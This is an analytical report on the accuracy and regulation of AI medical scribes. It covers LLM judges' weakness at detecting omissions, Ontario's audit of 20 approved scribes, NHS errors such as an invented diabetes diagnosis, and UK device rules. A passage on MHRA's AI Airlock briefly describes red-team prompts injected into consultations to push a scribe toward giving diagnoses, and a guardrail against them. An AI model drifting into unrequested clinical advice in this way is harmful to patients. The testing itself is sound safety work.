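One reason to automate the checking is that it saves time. The clinicians spent 1,618 hours on the preprint's 13,290 statements, or about 2.4 minutes per verdict. At that pace, one person would need nearly two and a half hours to check a summary with 60 facts. Rating a whole summary is quicker. *Artificial Authority*, a review of LLM judges in healthcare, cites a study in which physicians took about ten minutes per summary and the LLM judge took 22 seconds.

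### An omission leaves nothing to check

A claim checker checks only the claims a summary contains, so it can't detect omissions. If a summary of Mrs Keller's chart said only that she is 71, it would score 100%. Asking an LLM judge directly whether anything is missing also works poorly.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested this on consultation notes in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, a companion to their study of three scribes. They needed notes with a known gap, which existing collections could not provide. They audited 98 clinician-written reference notes and found at least one material discrepancy with the transcript in every note. They therefore listed the facts in each transcript, corrected the notes to match, and then removed, added or altered one fact at a time.

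Removing a fact was difficult because about a third of the facts appeared in more than one place. Of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact, only 71 passed the checks. The evaluation set contained 293 notes with an omission, 202 with added or altered content, and 112 intact notes for comparison.

Fox and colleagues then built eight versions of an LLM judge, one for each combination of three two-way choices. Each version looked for unsupported content alone or for missing content as well. It gave either a yes-or-no answer or a score out of ten, and the researchers asked it either once or eight times.

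The first measure was how often a judge rated the flawed note below the intact version, with ties counting as half, so chance is 0.5. The eight judges scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content, but between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions. A hospital would not have an intact version for comparison, so the second measure was how often a judge flagged a note when shown it alone. The table shows three of the eight judges and two alternative methods.

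| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Intact notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Looks for unsupported content, yes or no, asked once | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Also looks for missing content, yes or no, asked once | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Also looks for missing content, scored, asked eight times | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Lists the facts, then checks each one in separate steps | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Lists the facts, then checks them within one prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% |

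Telling the judge to look for missing content mostly made it flag more of both faulty and correct notes. Fox and colleagues saw the same effect on a separate set of physician-labelled texts, in which the errors were wrong statements rather than omissions. Adding completeness to the instructions raised the share of faulty texts flagged from 87.8% to 96.8% and the share of correct texts flagged from 52.8% to 72.9%, but did not make the judge better at telling the two apart.

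Their explanation is that an omission leaves no text for the model to point to. They cite earlier work outside medicine in which models found deletions more easily when researchers put a placeholder at each gap. Someone checking a real note can't do this because they don't know where the gaps are.

### Listing the facts before reading the note

The two methods at the bottom of the table replace one open question with many closed ones. In the first method, a model lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note. The next step removes weak or duplicate facts and grades the rest by severity, leaving about 38 per consultation. The judge then checks the note for each fact. For Mrs Keller, it would check whether the note mentions a penicillin rash, which is much easier than deciding whether the note is complete.

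The second method puts the same procedure into one prompt, at roughly a tenth of the cost per note. An automatic prompt optimiser wrote this prompt during the study. When the judge had to answer without reasoning first, the prompt scored only slightly above chance, with a paired score of 0.546 on the held-out notes. Letting the judge reason first raised that score to 0.669.

The researchers had switched off reasoning for all eight basic judges, which may explain part of their poor performance. When they gave one of the basic prompts to a Gemini model that cannot run without reasoning, it flagged 19.1% to 20.5% of notes with an omission and only 0.9% to 3.6% of intact ones. That is not far below the step-by-step method's result. Listing the facts helps, but the model and its settings also matter a good deal.

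Both methods still miss most omissions. In the scribe study, 15.4% of notes had a verified omission, or 154 in every 1,000. The single prompt would flag 57 of those 154 notes and 52 others, for a PPV of 52%. The step-by-step method would flag 38 of them and 23 others, for a PPV of 62%. These estimates are probably optimistic, because Fox and colleagues chose the flagging rules after seeing the results, and the benchmark cut-offs did not carry over to real scribe notes.

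The step-by-step method also resembles the way the researchers built the benchmark, which could give it an advantage. They partly address this by showing that a simpler fact-listing method with different prompts did about as well at telling flawed notes from intact ones. A physician, who was one of the authors, also reviewed ten notes on which the step-by-step method and the best basic judge had disagreed. Without knowing which method had produced which judgment, the physician agreed with the step-by-step method on all ten.

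Applying this remedy to a chart is harder because someone has to decide which facts matter. A one-page summary of 500 hospital notes must leave out most of their facts, while the note for a ten-minute consultation should include most of what was said. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, clinicians name the key facts for each case, and several language models vote on whether the summary includes them. The vote agreed with a panel of seven physicians at a kappa of 0.81, compared with 0.67 for a single physician. This method suits a fixed set of test cases, since clinicians could hardly list the key facts for every patient.

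### How many errors reviewers catch

Hospitals rely on clinicians to catch errors that the software misses. Biro and colleagues tested this in a simulation with AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. According to PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians each reviewed 18 drafts, four of which contained errors. The medical reference service epocrates reports that 13 to 15 of the 20 failed to deal adequately with the errors. The physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts without any edits, so some must have edited a draft but left the error in. Even so, 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

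The study included only 20 physicians and four faulty drafts, so the exact rates are uncertain. Fox and colleagues point out that these physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors, so human reviewers may not share the judges' particular difficulty in noticing missing content. But replies to patients are much shorter than chart summaries, and no one has compared people and judges on the same notes.

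Basu and Huynh give a far more favourable figure, reporting that human oversight reduced hallucinations by 85% to 95%. Only seven of their 44 studies examined oversight, and most of the 44 were of moderate quality. The systems they describe also involve continuing oversight by experts, who probably check more thoroughly than a doctor clearing an inbox.

In a study at NYU Langone, residents edited summaries of 100 general medicine admissions, some drafted by a tool in Epic's system and others by physicians. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization* reports that the AI drafts needed less editing and that the edited summaries were about as good overall, but contained more invented details. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* links this to the tendency to trust polished AI text. The lighter editing seems to reflect both better drafts and less careful reading.

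Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) reports a more encouraging pilot. Errors were rare and physicians felt less burnt out, though they saved less time than they thought. According to the journalist Hughes, 11 physicians took part over ten weeks. If the error count depends on what busy physicians noticed, it may be too low, since errors can go unnoticed, as they did in the faulty drafts that were sent out in Biro and colleagues' study.

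Automated flags could direct reviewers to the claims most likely to be wrong. But clinicians in Chung and colleagues' study needed 2.4 minutes per claim, and at that rate, checking the seven flagged facts in a typical IP Insights summary would take about 17 minutes. Showing the relevant passages beside each flag could shorten this considerably, though the reviewer would still have to search the rest of the record for anything the summary left out.

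## Ontario's audit of 20 approved AI scribes

A family doctor can hardly check hundreds of notes before choosing an AI scribe. Supply Ontario, the Canadian province's purchasing agency, did some of this checking for doctors. It invited scribe companies to bid and approved 20 of them from April 2025. Doctors may still use other products, but those on the list are discounted. In *Enhancing Patient Care* (2025), the agency told clinicians that the approved products met provincial requirements for clinical functions, security and privacy.

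The province's auditor general, Shelley Spence, examined how Supply Ontario had chosen the 20 scribes. Her special report of May 2026, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government*, shows that all 20 had made errors in Supply Ontario's own test. Spence's office reviewed the bids, the scores and the evaluators' comments, but did not test any scribes itself.

### Two recordings and forty notes

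Supply Ontario sent every bidder the same two recordings of simulated consultations. The companies ran the recordings through their scribes and returned the notes with a signed statement that nobody had edited them. Medical professionals from two partner organisations, Ontario Health and OntarioMD, then judged whether the notes were accurate and complete.

| Error | Products, out of 20 |
|---|---|
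| Recorded a different drug from the one prescribed | 12 |
| Invented content | 9 |
| Missed mental-health details in at least one note | 17 |
| Missed mental-health details in both notes | 6 |

Some scribes added blood tests or a referral for therapy that nobody in the recording had mentioned. The evaluators also found an invented examination result, "no masses found", like the "Heart sounds normal" in Mrs Keller's note.

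The last two rows show why accounts of the audit differ. Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026) reports that 17 products missed mental-health details. The C.D. Howe Institute's *Scaling Up* (2026), a summary of a policy meeting at which Spence spoke, reports omissions in 30% of products, which corresponds to the six that failed in both tests.

All these figures count products, so they look worse than a rate per note would. Between them, the nine products that invented content did so in 9 to 18 of the 40 notes. Since every product made at least one error, at least half of the notes must have contained one.

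None of Ontario's products produced two clean notes, so at least half of the notes contained errors. That is high compared with Fox and colleagues' strict review, which found errors in 31% of notes from three newer scribes. At that rate, about half of Ontario's products would have produced two clean notes. The older products may have been worse, or the recordings harder. The evaluators may also have applied a standard closer to Fox and colleagues' lenient review, which found an error in nearly every note, but the audit does not include their instructions. Because every product received the same recordings, a single unclear drug name could account for many of the 12 wrong drugs.

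### Twenty points out of 530

In the first of two bidding stages, companies declared that their products met the basic requirements, such as security controls and comprehensive notes. In the second, evaluators awarded up to 530 points.

| Criterion | Maximum points | Share of total | Average for the 20 approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 30% | 136 |
| Privacy and legal controls | 120 | 23% | 83 |
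| Security controls, risk assessments and outside audits | 93 | 18% | 55 |
| Acceptance of the standard contract | 53 | 10% | 47 |
| Clinical format, such as templates and handling several speakers | 47 | 9% | 43 |
| Business, such as price and training | 28 | 5% | 23 |
| Accuracy of the notes | 20 | 4% | 12 |
| Bias controls | 10 | 2% | 6 |

A company needed 371 points to qualify, and no criterion had its own minimum, so a product could score zero for accuracy and still be approved. The average approved company scored 405 points, including 12 for accuracy, and would still have passed by 22 points without those 12. A company with full marks on every other criterion could have scored zero for accuracy, bias and security and finished with 407.

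Presence in Ontario carried eight times as much weight as accuracy. It was worth 159 of the 530 points, so a company with no presence there would have needed full marks on everything else to reach the pass mark of 371. Heidi, an Australian company, was missing from the first list and protested in *Dear Canadian clinicians* (2025) that the process was out of touch with clinicians. It joined the list in 2026. The audit gives only average scores, so it is unclear whether the points for local presence had kept Heidi off.

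Doctors could not have predicted these findings from the program's launch. OntarioMD's chief medical officer called the list "a curated selection" and named documentation accuracy among the criteria that primary care physicians had helped develop (*AI scribe Vendor of Record (VOR) program created for Ontario doctors*, Canadian Healthcare Technology, 2025).

### What two consultations can tell a buyer

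Two consultations reveal little about how often a product makes errors. Ontario's evaluators gave points, but suppose a buyer instead rejected any product that made an error in either note. A product that errs on 30% of notes would pass 49% of the time (0.7²), and one that errs on 10% would pass 81% of the time (0.9²). If half the bidders were of each kind, 38% of those that passed would have the 30% error rate.

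Adding consultations helps only if the buyer also tolerates some errors. Otherwise the test rejects most of the better products too.

| Test | Product that errs on 10% of notes passes | Product that errs on 30% of notes passes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 notes, no errors allowed | 81% | 49% |
| 9 notes, no errors allowed | 39% | 4% |
| 50 notes, up to 9 with errors | 98% | 4% |

These figures assume that companies submit the first note their product writes. Ontario's bidders produced their notes offline, and Spence points out that they could have run the recordings several times. If a company ran each recording three times and submitted the best note, a product that errs on 30% of notes would pass the two-note test about 95% of the time. Since all 20 products still showed errors, few companies can have done this with much success. Spence recommended live demonstrations, and the C.D. Howe Institute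 reports that a later national scribe programme used them.

The mental-health results show that ranking products is harder than rejecting bad ones. Seventeen of the 20 products missed mental-health details in at least one of their two notes, and six missed them in both, so 23 of the 40 notes had omissions. If every product had the same 57.5% chance of missing details in each note, we would expect about 16 to fail at least once and about seven to fail twice. The actual results are very close to this, so they give no reason to think any product was better than the others at recording mental-health problems.

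A buyer needs about 60 notes from each product to distinguish one that errs on 10% of notes from one that errs on 30%, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance threshold. Distinguishing 20% from 30% takes about 290 notes from each. A full ranking of twenty products would take even more because there are 190 pairs to compare, so a buyer would do better to sort the products into a few broad groups.

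The consultations also have to be varied enough to expose differences between products, with accents, background noise, several speakers and doctors who correct themselves. The companies should not have seen them before. Graders need a written definition of an error and should not know which product wrote which note. A second round of grading under a different instruction would show whether the products' ranking holds. Fifty consultations run through 20 products would produce 1,000 notes. At the price Fox and colleagues paid, having models search them for errors would cost less than $1,000, so most of the money would go to making the recordings and having people check the findings.

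### Declarations in place of reports

Supply Ontario asked bidders for outside evidence of security, such as a SOC 2 Type 2 report, in which an independent auditor assesses whether a company's controls work as intended. All 20 approved companies declared that they had the necessary documents, but 11 supplied neither a SOC 2 Type 2 report nor an equivalent certificate, and five supplied no assessments of security threats and privacy risks.

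The bidding rules let vendors give a later date for sending the documents. But Supply Ontario's web page for buyers, *Tender-20123*, says that vendors had to provide at least one recognised certification. More than half of the listed vendors had not provided one when they bid.

The evaluators checked whether the reports they did receive were on time and whether they noted any exceptions, but not whether they covered risks specific to AI. They accepted the companies' word that patient data stayed in Canada. Companies had to describe their precautions against bias but did not have to supply test results. Two recordings were unlikely to show whether a scribe mishears some accents.

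Danyaal Raza and Sheryl Spithoff, family doctors who use scribes, argue in Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run* that this reliance on companies' own statements matters more than the hallucinations that made headlines. They have a good case because a doctor can notice a wrong drug in a note but cannot inspect a company's servers.

Ontario relied on doctors to catch errors in the notes. OntarioMD advised doctors to check every note, but the scribes did not have to make them confirm they had. A compulsory sign-off would record who accepted a note, but not whether the doctor had read it carefully. In Biro and colleagues' simulation, physicians often sent faulty drafts unedited.

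### An uninvited transcriber at a hospital meeting

Spence's report also mentions a privacy breach that happened before the list existed. The privacy commissioner's office describes the breach in *IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (2025), a letter to the unnamed hospital.

On 23 September 2024, physicians at the hospital held an online meeting about patients with liver disease. Otter.ai, a general transcription tool that the hospital had not approved, joined the meeting and recorded it. It then emailed the participants a summary and access to the transcript. The account belonged to a physician who had left the hospital in June 2023. He had installed Otter on his own device that September, and the tool found the meeting link in his personal calendar because the organiser had never removed him from the invitation.

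The transcript included the names, diagnoses and treatment of seven patients. Of the 65 people on the recipient list, 53 confirmed that they had deleted the email or never received it, and the other 12 appeared to have left the hospital. The hospital told the former physician to ask Otter to delete the recording, but he did not respond. The commissioner's office told the hospital that it should have asked Otter directly.

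Otter may have transcribed every word correctly, but it should not have had access to the meeting, and no test of note quality would detect that. An approved list of tools would probably not have helped either, because the account holder no longer worked at the hospital. The hospital has since blocked such tools on its own network, but its firewall cannot stop one that joins a meeting from a device outside that network. The commissioner's office recommended a virtual lobby, which could stop such a tool because the host has to admit each participant.

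### "Training mode" and products from 2024

According to Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*, Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for procurement, replied that the errors arose in "training mode" and not in use with doctors. That is true of the test, which involved no real patients. But the products that made the errors were then approved, and the audit describes no second test to check whether the companies had fixed them.

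A health ministry spokesperson told Giancola and Vescera that about 5,000 Ontario physicians use scribes and that there are no known reports of harm to patients (*How an approved medical transcription tool is linked to an AI-generated news website*). Such reports depend on someone tracing the harm back to the note. If a scribe leaves out a patient's depression and the next doctor misses it, the patient and doctor may never learn that the note was the reason.

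The consultant Will Falk, quoted by Canadian Healthcare Technology, objected that the audit judged scribes from 2024 and a single procurement. He also said that every serious deployment assumes clinicians review the notes. Glauser, a correspondent for the medical publisher JMIR, similarly reports that physicians consider scribes accurate when combined with their own review.

Falk is right that the results cannot describe the scribes of 2026. But their age also counts against the list, because the approvals run until April 2028 while the software keeps changing. When Supply Ontario (2026) reopened the list to new companies in January, it barred those already approved from applying, so the old products did not have to compete again. Rerunning the two recordings would take little work and would show how much those products have improved. Fox and colleagues' results from this summer suggest that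 scribes in general still make many errors.

### What Supply Ontario accepted

| Spence's recommendation | Supply Ontario's reply |
|---|---|
| Give accuracy, bias, security and privacy more weight | Rejected |
| Set minimum scores for them | Accepted for future AI purchases |
| Adopt good practice from elsewhere, such as England | Accepted; will review the privacy commissioner's guidelines |
| Make scribes require users to confirm that they have reviewed the note | Accepted, but will first study whether it is feasible |
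| Obtain outside security reports every year and with every bid | Accepted; yearly reports are in current contracts, reports with bids "where feasible" |
| Require evidence of bias testing, or do the testing | Accepted; companies will have to supply results |
| Require live demonstrations | Accepted, but will only "consider" using them |

Supply Ontario rejected the first recommendation, saying that the two stages together gave these criteria enough weight. This is unconvincing for accuracy, since the first stage relied on the companies' declarations. Minimum scores would do more good than higher weights, because a product that wrote poor notes would then fail no matter how many points it earned for having an office in Toronto. But Supply Ontario says the new minimums are meant to emphasise security and privacy, and does not mention accuracy.

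Most of these promises also concern future purchases. Only the yearly security reports clearly apply to the companies already on the list.

### Developments up to December 2026

In June 2026, Giancola and Vescera reported that ADGScribe, one of the approved products, advertised praise from two doctors who are not registered anywhere in Canada. Their photographs appeared on other websites under different names. The company did not answer the reporters' questions, and Supply Ontario still listed the product after adding the new vendors. Fake testimonials are a reason to doubt a company's declarations, on which much of the approval rested, though they are not evidence of bad notes. The opposition's health critic called for the whole process to start again.

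The province did not do that. In July it began buying a single medical record system for all its primary care practices, again with Supply Ontario's help, according to Santis Health's *Rapid Recap* (2026). Raza and Spithoff had urged the agency to apply the lessons of the scribe audit before starting that much larger purchase.

The C.D. Howe Institute reported in August that the government said it had already acted on some of the recommendations. Spence's office checks such claims after two years and again after five, so its first check is due in 2028, around the time the scribe arrangement's first term ends. CP24's preview of her 1 December annual report, *Ontario auditor general releasing annual report on subway routes, animal welfare* (2026), does not mention scribes among the subjects.

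Three days later, *Patients should say no to AI "scribes" in Canadian health care* (Pettigrew and Longhurst, 2026) urged patients to refuse consent, arguing among other things that a clinician's review does not guarantee an accurate note. Refusing may not be easy. A participant in the C.D. Howe Institute's meeting described a physician who declined to see a patient who had asked for the scribe to stay off.

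## England's AI scribes: reported errors and self-certified suppliers

England, like Ontario, relies on staff to check what AI writes before it enters a patient's record. In two reported cases, staff did not catch a false diagnosis.

### A diagnosis from "Health Hospital"

*UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) describes a healthy London man in his mid-twenties who received an invitation to an eye screening for people with diabetes. He had never had diabetes and assumed it was a clerical error. At a routine blood test the next day, a nurse questioned the diagnosis, and they looked through his record together.

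One entry in a man's medical record, marked "generated by Annie AI", listed type 2 diabetes along with drugs and doses. It also attributed chest pain and breathlessness to "likely angina due to coronary artery disease". He had none of these. The entry left out that he had gone to hospital around that time with severe tonsillitis.

Anima Health's Annie is a document tool, not a scribe. It reads letters sent to a family practice and suggests a summary and diagnosis codes for staff to check. The false entry gave the sender's address as "Health Hospital", 456 Care Road, "Health City", so it looks more like a sample letter than a garbled account of tonsillitis. Perhaps the model could not read the real letter and wrote a typical one, but the cause is unknown, and Anima did not answer Nolan's questions. A program that checked whether the hospital exists would have stopped this entry.

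The staff member who checked the summary spotted the mistake but, according to Matthew Noble, a doctor who spoke for the NHS, got distracted while correcting it and saved the original version. Noble called this a "one-off case of human error" and said that a person reviews every document. Another NHS employee told Nolan that such slips are fairly inevitable when an AI system writes completely inaccurate summaries. The employee's view seems closer to the truth, because a distracted person can save a false summary only if the software has produced one. Requiring staff to confirm each new diagnosis separately would make such slips less likely.

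The patient was lucky that the false diabetes entry apparently triggered a letter. The false angina might have stayed in his record until a doctor relied on it.

### The missing "null"

The second case comes from Healthwatch England, the official patient watchdog. An AI scribe's summary stated that a woman had demyelination, a form of nerve damage that occurs in multiple sclerosis, but her MRI result was "null demyelination", meaning the scan had found none. The woman, who works in the NHS, recognised the error, and the hospital corrected the summary only after she queried it, according to the Guardian's *Doctors' AI scribes get names of drugs and diagnoses wrong* (2026). In Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026), a patient whose account matches hers calls the experience "very traumatising" and says staff described the mistake as a typo.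 The published accounts name neither the hospital nor the supplier, and include no reply from the supplier.

The speech recognition may have failed to transcribe "null", or the language model may have dropped it from a correct transcript. A program that compares notes with transcripts would catch only the second mistake. The clinician who approved the summary should have caught either one by checking the summary against the scan report.

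The diagnosis was a hallucination because the source did not support it, although The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* argues that no hallucination misled anyone, since the scribe had only got a real sentence slightly wrong. Testers can look for this error by using pairs of scripts that differ only in a single "no", "null" or "ruled out" and checking that the notes differ too.

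Other patients reported similar failures. One scribe replaced a drug with a similarly named one, and another left out a consultant's instruction to get a repeat prescription for migraine medication. A third recorded advice to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed.

### Why 44 stories give no error rate

Healthwatch England gathered 44 accounts through a short opt-in survey. It also commissioned YouGov to poll a representative sample of 4,039 adults in April 2026. The poll measured attitudes to scribes, not how often they make mistakes.

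People were almost evenly split on the government's plan to introduce scribes (38% supported it and 37% opposed it), but more strongly opposed it (21%) than strongly supported it (11%). At a routine health check, 48% would be comfortable with a scribe, but only 23% would be when discussing domestic abuse. Most people (81%) wanted staff to tell them about the scribe and ask for consent, and 69% would feel more comfortable if the professional clearly committed to checking its output.

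Most of the scribe audits counted errors in drafts, but the 44 accounts come from patients, who usually see what a clinician has already approved, so they reveal errors that survived review. They also suggest new tests. A patient with a communication disability found that the AI notes did not reflect what they had meant to say, a problem that recordings of fluent actors would never expose. Healthwatch North Yorkshire's *AI in NHS care* mentions a case from the British Institute of Radiology in which the recording stopped halfway through a consultation and the software made up the rest. Testers could reproduce that by cutting a recording off halfway.

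Some harms from AI scribes can't be detected by reading the note. One patient, who learned about the scribe only afterwards, would not have told the doctor certain things had they known. A note can also be accurate but omit information the patient chose to withhold.

None of this gives an error rate, because nobody knows how many consultations the 44 people represent, and people with a bad experience are more likely to write in. Patients also miss most errors. If 300 of 1,000 notes contained an error, one patient in ten read the note, and one reader in five recognised the error, only six patients would notice anything, and fewer would report it. Nearly 90% of the 2,795 people in the poll who had had a recent appointment were not aware of any scribe. Many of those appointments probably had none, but patients who don't know a scribe was used cannot report its mistakes as scribe errors.

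Patients may also blame a scribe for a person's mistake. *Quarter of patients 'have found errors in their medical records'* (Campbell, 2025) reports that almost one in four of the 1,800 adults in an earlier Healthwatch England survey had found errors in their records. People wrote many of those records without AI. Healthwatch England says it is unclear whether scribes' summaries contain more or fewer inaccuracies than clinicians' own notes.

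### Hazard logs and safety cases

English rules on software safety apply to every AI scribe in the NHS, whether or not it counts as a medical device. The rules are needed because software faults can affect many people. *The NHS's digital blind spot* (Grimes and Oskrochi, 2025) cites a failure in the national breast screening system that affected 122,000 women, and coding errors in QRisk2, a heart disease risk calculator, that affected 270,000 people.

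The supplier has to follow a clinical safety standard called DCB0129, and the hospital or practice that uses the product has to follow a companion standard, DCB0160. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* sets out the main steps for the hospital:

1. Appoint a Clinical Safety Officer and identify how the product could harm patients.
2. Obtain the supplier's safety case report, which argues from evidence that the product is acceptably safe, and ask for its rates of errors and omissions.
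3. Write a local safety case, a hazard log and a data protection assessment.
4. Train staff, and make sure that they approve each output before anyone acts on it.
5. Audit notes and review incidents once the scribe is in use, with data collected independently of the supplier.

A hazard log lists each way a product could cause harm and what the organisation is doing about it. NHS England was still developing its templates when it issued the guidance, so the entry below, for the error in the demyelination case, is invented.

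| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The note gives a patient a condition that a test has ruled out |
| Possible causes | Speech recognition misses "no" or "null", or the model drops it |
| Possible harm | Distress, unnecessary treatment, a false diagnosis that later notes repeat |
| Severity | High |
| Supplier's control | The software highlights every new diagnosis and shows the words behind it |
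| Hospital's control | The clinician compares the diagnosis with the original test report |
| Evidence | 300 negative findings in scripted consultations, none reversed |
| Remaining risk | Up to about 1% of negative findings reversed before review |
| Owner and next review | Clinical Safety Officer; repeat the test after each model update |

The "remaining risk" line most needs a number. Even after 300 attempts without an error, a hospital whose clinicians dictate 10,000 negative findings a day could get up to about 100 reversed findings in its drafts each day. Clinicians' review determines how many reach the record, but it often failed in Biro and colleagues' simulation. The hazard is therefore not dealt with if the log lists "clinician checks the note" as the only control.

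NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a joint letter with the medicines and devices regulator, also asks hospital boards to secure contractual rights to check performance when the supplier updates its AI model. They have a financial reason to do so. NHS England warns that a hospital may be liable for a scribe's errors because it cannot transfer its duty of care to a supplier, although there is little case law so far.

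### A register that suppliers certify themselves

NHS England opened a national register of scribe suppliers in January 2026. Its *NHS backs AI notetaking to free up more face-to-face care* (2026) announced 19 suppliers, said the technology "accurately" generates transcriptions and summaries, and estimated that it could save up to two or three minutes per consultation. The register has since grown to 30 suppliers.

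The suppliers themselves certify that they meet the requirements. NHS England checks only that their submissions are complete and does not endorse any supplier. Its *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry* leaves "all assurance and decision-making" to the local organisation. Supply Ontario's test was small, but it used the same two recordings for every product.

NHS England's *Supplier Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) Self Certified Registry*, the official notice to suppliers, asked for registration as a Class I medical device (the lowest-risk class), a DTAC assessment (the NHS's assessment of digital products), and evidence of benefit in the NHS. A case study could serve as that evidence, but one that measured only time saved would not show how often the scribe invents a symptom.

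The register does save buyers some work by putting suppliers' documents, including their plans for monitoring performance, in one place. A large hospital may have the staff to examine them, but a small practice probably does not. *Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device* (2026), a preprint on scribes in British primary care, found that clinicians lacked support to verify suppliers' claims about regulatory status and data handling. Testing 30 suppliers once, centrally, would be cheaper than having hundreds of organisations test them separately.

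### When a scribe counts as a medical device

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices in the UK. Under its guidance of 29 July 2026, *Ambient voice technology-enabled products*, a scribe is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis, monitoring or treatment; use in a hospital is not enough to make it one. The MHRA infers the intended purpose from the manufacturer's instructions, labels and advertising.

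The guidance works through nine examples.

| What the product does | Medical device? |
|---|---|
| Transcribes a consultation | No |
| Summarises a consultation for a clinician to review | No |
| Turns a summary into structured data, such as a medication list, for review | No |
| Suggests codes for conditions that someone named aloud | No |
| Drafts a letter or discharge summary, including from the patient's record | No |
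| Offers "generated insights" with possible diagnoses or treatments | Yes |
| Only summarises, but its maker claims that it "guides diagnosis" | Yes |
| Saves notes without review and orders tests by itself | Yes |
| Analyses dictation and test results to suggest diagnoses | Yes |

Two identical summarisers can therefore be regulated differently because of how they are advertised. A disclaimer such as "not for diagnosis" does not help a manufacturer that makes medical claims elsewhere. The exemption covers summaries, letters and codes, where most of the NHS errors described here arose, as well as transcription, the only function The Next Web describes as exempt.

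A scribe that counts as a medical device is Class I by default, and its manufacturer can register it without outside certification. If the scribe allows "direct diagnosis", it is Class IIa and requires certification by an approved body. Direct diagnosis includes giving decisive information for a diagnosis, such as the probability that a patient has a disease.

The guidance seems to have relaxed the rules. The law firm Burges Salmon had read earlier MHRA guidance as treating software that writes consultation summaries into a patient's record as a medical device. Bristows' *New MHRA guidance on regulation of Ambient Voice Technology (AI Scribes)* attributes the uncertainty to ambiguous wording from February 2025. techUK's *Ambient voice technology regulation* (2026), a statement from the technology industry's trade body, welcomed the clarity. BMJ's *AI scribes* reports that doctors and patient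 advocates were dismayed, because the ruling relies on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they have no training to assess.

MHRA's position follows from a law that defines devices by purpose, which is a poor guide to risk. The scribe that lost the word "null" was apparently doing exempt work. Annie was registered as a Class I device in 2025, but it suggests codes and a summary for staff to review. That closely resembles the exempt examples, though these concern voice products. Device manufacturers must monitor their products after sale and report serious incidents to MHRA. Makers of exempt scribes have no such duty under device law, so a pattern of errors across several hospitals could take longer to emerge.

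EU device law, which has applied since May 2021 and also covers Northern Ireland, puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment decisions in Class IIa or higher. A scribe that suggests diagnoses therefore needs outside certification. A tool that only documents a consultation may fall outside device law. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, treats AI in a medical device as high-risk if the device needs outside certification. The resulting duties are due to start in August 2027 under the Act's original timetable, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them.

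### What the AI Airlock trials measured

MHRA also runs the AI Airlock, a programme in which companies test products alongside the regulator. Its *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026) describes how Tortus AI, the company behind the 1.47% hallucination rate, examined whether its scribe drifts from documentation into clinical decision support.

The test split each note into short pieces and compared them with the transcript and anything the clinician had typed. GPT-5.2 then judged whether each unsupported piece could affect a diagnosis, a prescription or any other clinical decision. If even one could, the whole note counted as having drifted. Tortus tried two safeguards: a filter that removes hallucinations and a guardrail that blocks improper instructions typed by the user.

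| Safeguards switched on | Simulated notes with drift | Real notes with drift |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 56% | 39% |
| Instruction guardrail | 42% | 30% |
| Hallucination filter | 13% | 17% |
| Both | 10% | 20% |

The hallucination filter worked in both the simulation and real consultations. The guardrail had a clear effect only in the simulation, where testers added a prompt to every consultation, sometimes asking for a diagnosis or treatment plan. Real clinicians rarely do that, and the guardrail had no statistically significant effect on their notes. A safeguard can therefore look valuable in red-teaming but do little to reduce everyday errors, though it may still be worth having against a rare attack.

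MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) describes the 39% as notes with "out-of-scope performance", but the figure is better understood as a hallucination rate. In the simulation without safeguards, 2.1% of the pieces were unsupported and 2.2% counted as drift. With both safeguards, the figures were 0.2% and 0.3%. Drift should never exceed unsupported content, so the measurements are somewhat inconsistent, but the judge evidently classed almost any unsupported statement as one that could affect care. One example was an invented statement that a patient had no known exposure to asbestos. Such an error is dangerous in a note, but it does not make the scribe a diagnostic tool.

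This reading is more relevant to patients. Even with both safeguards on, a fifth of real notes contained an unsupported statement that the judge considered potentially consequential. The figure excludes omissions, and the filter cannot catch a word that speech recognition has already dropped. Tortus tested its own product and wrote up the results.

The Airlock's other main finding was a warning from participants that clinicians may check less carefully as they get used to a reliable product. Human review could then offer less protection just as the remaining errors become harder to spot. Participants suggested tracking how long clinicians spend on each note and how much they edit it. Members of the programme's expert committee also pointed out that nobody verifies a Class I manufacturer's statement of intended purpose before the product goes on sale.

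According to MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop*, participants proposed that makers of products outside medical device law publish a "disqualification statement" explaining why their product is not a device and how they prevent it from becoming one. MHRA could not enforce this.

### Learner plates for new models

The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which MHRA set up to advise on new rules, reported on 10 September 2026. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) summarises the commission's main proposals. New AI models would start under close supervision and receive fuller authorisation based on real-world results. Manufacturers would face continuous monitoring, and MHRA would get stronger enforcement powers. The public could look up safety information and incidents for each device.

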